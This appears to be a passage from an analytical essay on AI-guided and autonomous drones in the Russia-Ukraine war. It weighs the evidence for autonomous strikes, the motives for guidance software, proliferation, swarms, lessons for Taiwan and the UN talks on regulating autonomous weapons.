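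This is good evidence, with some gaps. Ukrainian officials examined the wreckage and described the code, and the Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the article doesn't show the drone that killed the three people. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and Meduza both call it fully autonomous. That overstates its autonomy a little if a person had already decided to attack the station and the software only chose what to hit there. The drone did more on its own than guidance software that steers to a target a pilot has chosen, but less than a drone that roams an area and attacks whatever it recognises.

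It is less clear how many such drones Russia flies. Three days before the strike, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported mass use, while Ukrainian officials described the attacks as tests that had begun in May. The two descriptions may be compatible, since Stepanenko had reported a year earlier that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones a day of a type resembling the V2U, still in test groups of two to six.

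Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that his country's forces were also testing AI that selects targets in Russian-held Crimea. Toggweiler reports in *Ukraine*, an article for the Swiss news site Watson, that a Ukrainian unit had used autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers and destroy a lorry two years before the article came out.

Makers' claims run some way ahead of what other people have seen:

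| Task for the software | What makers and officials claim | What others have observed |
|---|---|---|
| Steering to a target the pilot chose | The Ukrainian firm ZIR says its module locks on from 1 km and hits targets moving at up to 64 km/h (CSIS) | The only use of machine vision at scale before the July strike (Meduza) |
| Navigating without satellite signals | The Fourth Law plans to do it with stored maps and cameras (CSIS) | Terrain images on the computer of a Russian Molniya (Meduza) |
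| Choosing what to attack | Ukraine's GOGOL-M carrier drone can find targets and strike them with two FPV drones up to 300 km away (Stepanenko) | Russian Molniyas around Zaporizhzhia, on wreckage evidence (The Insider) |

### Telling jamming apart from cost and manpower

Guidance software solves several problems at once, so its spread doesn't show which one led armies to adopt it. Stepanenko writes that Ukraine developed machine vision in response to Russian electronic warfare and to stop losing drones whose signal had failed, which is fairly direct evidence of motive. But hills, buildings and Ukraine's own jammers also block signals. Bondar adds that pilots sometimes face a delay of two to three seconds, which makes a moving vehicle very hard to hit even with a perfect connection.

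Armies also have a financial motive for autonomy. Bondar found that a strike could take one or two drones with guidance software, compared with eight or nine without it. Suppose a drone costs $500 and a guidance module costs $100, the top of The Fourth Law's price range for its modules. Eight drones without the module cost $4,000, and two with it cost $1,200. An army would want that saving whether or not jamming had caused the misses. Radio silence is useful too, since Zakharchenko notes that the new Molniyas may evade conventional drone detectors.

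Mission records could separate these causes. An army would need to compare the same type of drone with and without the software, flown by pilots of similar skill, under heavy jamming and under almost none. If the software helped a lot under heavy jamming but little elsewhere, jamming would be the main problem it solves. If it helped about as much in both conditions, its benefit would come from easier flying and fewer wasted drones. Neither Bondar nor Stepanenko had such records.

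The National Guard could provide another test, because its fibre-optic drones avoid jamming but still need pilots. If Guard units lose interest in guidance software once they have enough cable, they probably wanted it because of jamming. If they keep asking for it at the same short ranges, the more likely reasons are too few good pilots and too many missed targets.

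## What other countries should learn from the war

Both armies have moved toward guidance software whose parts are cheap and mostly commercial, so other armies and armed groups can buy them too. Konaev addressed this most clearly in two short warnings from early 2024, one about companies that test their products in Ukraine and one about drone swarms.

### Companies that test their products in Ukraine

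Konaev told Bergengruen in February 2024 that the prospects for proliferation, the spread of a weapon or military technology to more states, armed groups or companies, were "crazy." She noted that most companies then working in Ukraine said they shared American national security goals, and asked what would happen when they didn't.

The article doesn't give her full reasoning, but its other interviews help explain her worry. A company that brings software to Ukraine gets data from real combat that it could not get at home. Palantir, an American data-analysis firm, says its targeting models improve with each strike. The head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI said Ukrainian engineers had made its product "a lot better". When the war ends, these companies will keep their improved products and look for new customers. Governments may have trouble controlling where the products go because,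 as Steve Blank of Stanford told Bergengruen, most of the critical technologies in this war are commercial and did not come from federally funded laboratories.

Ukrainian officials had good reason to invite the companies in. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, said desperation drove the policy at first, when Russia was threatening to topple the government. Later he and his deputies saw a chance to build an industry that could support the economy after the war, and began advertising Ukraine as "the best test ground for all the newest tech". By early 2024 their platform for military inventions had received more than 1,145 submissions, and troops were testing hundreds of them. Ukraine is fighting for its existence and can hardly refuse help because a supplier might change sides in ten years. It has also become more selective about which firms it lets near the front, and tries to keep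 battlefield data for its own industry.

Palantir gave Ukraine free software that combines satellite images, drone footage and reports from the ground, then suggests targets to officers. Alex Karp, the chief executive, says it is "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". That is hard to check, and Karp has an obvious interest in saying it. Ukraine's own Delta system combines much of the same information. Bill LaPlante, who was then in charge of buying weapons at the Pentagon, told a conference in November 2023 that "the tech bros aren't helping us too much". If he was right, the spread of tech companies' software is also less alarming than Konaev suggested.

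Konaev was right that the technology would spread. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister from 2019 to 2020, describes the use of drones in the Gaza and Iran wars and their growing use in Africa. But armies have often learned by copying their enemies, without any company changing sides. In *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defence programme at CNAS, found that Russia quickly copied Ukraine's use of FPV racing drones as weapons.

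It is harder to find a company that tested its products in Ukraine and then worked against American interests. Palantir made a deal with Israel's defence ministry in January 2024, but Israel is an American ally. SpaceX's decision to cut Russian units off from Starlink in 2026 helped Ukraine, but it is a better reason to ask Konaev's question because it showed how much an army can lose when one company changes its policy.

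### Swarms and the race to keep pace

In April 2024 Konaev told Bajak that the spread of swarm technology, which Bajak's sentence calls "unchecked", "could lead to more instability and conflict around the world". One person can supervise dozens of drones in a swarm. During a 2023 exercise at Fort Moore in Georgia, a soldier with 20 minutes of training managed a 45-drone swarm for two and a half hours. (He did play video games.)

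Bajak's article suggests two ways that swarms could make the world less stable. First, swarming depends mainly on software, which is fairly easy to steal or give away, so militants and rogue states could acquire it cheaply. China might also offer it to America's enemies. The second is the arms race. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, expected China to speed up if the United States went "full speed ahead". Konaev's one quoted sentence doesn't show which worried her more.

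Governments reply that they have to keep up. US officials say they have no choice but to match China, and Chinese officials say AI weapons are inevitable, so China must have them too. Danylo Tsvok, the head of Ukraine's military AI centre, told the Associated Press that AI was "about our survival". Necessity is a much better argument for Ukraine, which is already under attack, than for the United States and China, which are each helping to create the pressure they cite.

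In *U.S. and Chinese Military AI Purchases* (2023), Konaev, Fedasiuk and colleagues examined procurement records that the two militaries published between April and November 2020. They identified 300 American and 119 Chinese AI contracts and looked at seven areas, including autonomous vehicles, surveillance, logistics and target recognition. According to CSET's summary, the two militaries gave comparable attention to similar uses of AI, especially autonomous vehicles and tools for intelligence and surveillance. Neither seemed to be buying much AI for command and control, though the researchers caution that their method may have missed some of these purchases.

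One would expect this if the two countries were keeping pace with each other, but it doesn't show that either was reacting to the other. Many records did not fit any of the seven categories, and the sample covers only eight months of a pandemic year. It also predates the full-scale invasion, so it can't show what either military learned from Ukraine.

The brief's findings about suppliers may matter more for proliferation. The 300 American contracts went to 249 vendors, and the 119 Chinese contracts went to 102. A later CSET study of 2,857 Chinese military AI contract notices from 2023 and 2024 found 1,560 winning organisations, 1,222 of which appeared only once. A government trying to stop the technology from spreading would therefore have to watch hundreds of small suppliers as well as the big arms companies.

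After the brief came out, Konaev told the Wall Street Journal that the US military was "learning a great deal" from Ukraine about the value of these technologies in battle. CSET's *China, U.S. Test Intelligent Drone Swarms in Race for Military AI Dominance* reproduces the comment without a date or any specific lessons. Other analysts disagree about what those lessons should be.

### Evolution or revolution

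Pettyjohn concluded in February 2024 that drones had transformed the battlefield through evolution rather than a "revolution in military affairs", a change so deep that armies have to rewrite their doctrine and reorganise around a new technology. People still flew most of the drones, few drones were part of a wider network, and their small explosive charges had only local effects and were much less powerful than artillery. The two armies also used drones in "stacks rather than swarms", with several pilots each flying their own drone and coordinating with one another. She accepted that drones with more autonomy and better connections to other weapons might bring a revolution later.

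Zagorodnyuk thinks it has already started, even though he considers fully autonomous weapons immature. Ukraine reportedly made and deployed four million drones in 2025. He says drone units make up 20% of the army's personnel but cause over 80% of enemy casualties. Control of the air at higher altitudes no longer protects soldiers from small drones flying just above the ground.

Other recent studies also describe a deep change. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, Kasapoglu describes a new paradigm in which drones still don't replace soldiers. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, Molloy finds that uncrewed systems are reshaping combat at every level, from individual soldiers to strategic command.

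The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* argues that warfare is evolving rather than undergoing a revolution, because neither army has managed a decisive breakthrough. Zagorodnyuk uses much the same fact as evidence of a revolution, because Western doctrine relies on large-scale manoeuvre and drones now inflict extremely heavy losses on armies that attempt it. His argument is stronger, because a technology that stops armies from attacking the way they trained to has changed war a great deal, even if nobody wins with it.

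The Marine Corps Association article also cites a RUSI finding that 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets in 2024. At $500 per drone, an army with those failure rates would spend between $1,250 and $2,500 for each one that arrived. That can still be good value if enough of the drones that arrive do real damage.

The disagreement is partly about timing, since Pettyjohn's survey of the war stops in September 2023. Her conclusion was not a reason to relax, and in 2026 she and Molly Campbell argued that the United States lacks the defences, doctrine and urgency to deal with enemy drones, according to Small Wars Journal's *America Isn’t Ready for a Drone War* (2026).

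The lessons from Ukraine apply most directly to NATO countries near Russia, which would face the same opponent and many of the same weapons. When 19 Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, NATO had to send aircraft, and intercepting the drones cost far more than the drones themselves. Zagorodnyuk asks how the alliance would respond to hundreds of drones.

### What Taiwan could copy

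Taiwan has already used Ukraine as a model. Bergengruen reported in 2024 that Taiwan had recruited commercial drone makers and aerospace firms to work inside its military. But a Chinese invasion would start very differently from the Russian one, and many of the drones that matter most in Ukraine would be useless at first.

In much of Ukraine the armies face each other across a few kilometres of fairly flat, open land, so an FPV drone that flies 5 to 15 kilometres can reach many of its targets. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. To attack an invasion fleet as it loaded in Chinese ports, Taiwan would need something like Ukraine's "mid-strike" drones, which hit targets roughly 30 to 300 kilometres away. It would also have to get them past China's air defences and jammers.

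The crossing would give Taiwan's defenders an opportunity that Ukraine's army doesn't have on land. A ship travelling at 15 knots would take almost five hours to cover 130 kilometres, and the soldiers on board couldn't split into groups of a few men and hide, the way Russian assault troops can in Ukraine. Ukraine's sea drones are the most relevant model here, because they have already attacked Russian warships. FPV drones are a poor model because their charges are so small that they more often disable a tank than destroy it, and a large ship is a much harder target. China could also send many ships at once, so Taiwan would need many sea drones as well as its anti-ship missiles.

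If Chinese troops got ashore, the fighting would start to resemble the war in Ukraine. Pilots hidden inland could attack the invaders with FPV drones while they were still crowded together on the beaches. Taiwan's cities and mountains would block many radio links, so fibre-optic drones might be useful there too. Konaev argued in 2022 that any army would struggle to take a large city. That should also hold in Taiwan, since her argument didn't depend on Russian incompetence or on drones.

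Supplies are probably the biggest difference. Ukraine built up its drone force with Chinese parts, and its allies can send weapons across its western land borders. If China attacked Taiwan, Taiwan could not count on buying Chinese parts, and a blockade could cut off everything else. American forces would have difficulties too. Bajak reports that researchers are still working on how to marshal hundreds of drones across the western Pacific.

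Taiwan would therefore need large stocks before a war began. It should be careful about relying on redesigning drones during the fighting, as Ukraine does, because that takes time and a steady supply of parts. Ukraine's practice of putting engineers in close contact with soldiers is easier to copy and can start in peacetime. Konaev does not appear to have commented on how the war's lessons apply to Taiwan.

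### Limits on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules (Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*). On 21 November, the members agreed to work out an "instrument" within two years but left open whether it would be binding.

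In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, published in a newsletter from Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, Løvold (2026) describes how the text became weaker during the last night. At about two in the morning the draft still directed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3.30 both were gone. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Farge that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The talks will continue, but Russia or the United States can still veto binding rules in 2028. Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, but countries that dislike it could refuse to join.

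A rule requiring a person to choose each target would let Ukraine keep its guidance software, but it would forbid the weapons that Kyrylo Budanov, who led Ukrainian military intelligence earlier in the war, has called for. Budanov told UNITED24 Media that Ukraine needs systems that can identify targets independently, and that it already has some in development.

Ukraine doesn't legally restrict military AI. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an interviewee says that the government has only a white paper, which has no legal force and aims not to limit the technology. As a practical reason for keeping people in control, the interviewee says that recognition software has mistaken a Ukrainian soldier for a Russian one. Armies have good reason to avoid such mistakes even without a treaty, but this argument for human control will weaken as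 the software improves.

Even a rule that everyone accepted might not achieve much. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline* warns that human control can exist in name only when targets come faster than any operator can review them. A badly written rule would allow a person to approve hundreds of targets without time to look at them.

A new rule on autonomous weapons may be hard to enforce. Russia used V2U drones against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026, according to Gwara Media, two months before the deadly Molniya strike in Zaporizhzhia. The laws of war already forbid deliberate attacks on civilians, so a state that ignores them may ignore a new rule too. Violations would also be hard to prove, because the same small computer can follow a target that a pilot chose or select its own, and an inspector would have to read the code to know which.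 Ukrainian investigators could read the code in Zaporizhzhia because the computer was not encrypted.

Autonomous weapons are not yet common, which is an argument for acting soon. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but no army has introduced them widely. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* urges governments to stop treating a complete ban as the only alternative to doing nothing. A narrower agreement might be easier to reach, although Russia's objection to the word "restrictions" suggests that Russia would resist a narrower agreement too.

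Konaev does not appear to have publicly supported or opposed a treaty, a ban or a required level of human control. Someone who shared both of her warnings could favour a treaty, or could instead prefer export controls, conditions on companies' contracts or an understanding between Washington and Beijing. The closest she has come to a recommendation on human control is her 2020 proposal that the Pentagon fund research on trust between people and machines, but that research would not settle which systems an army should be allowed to use.
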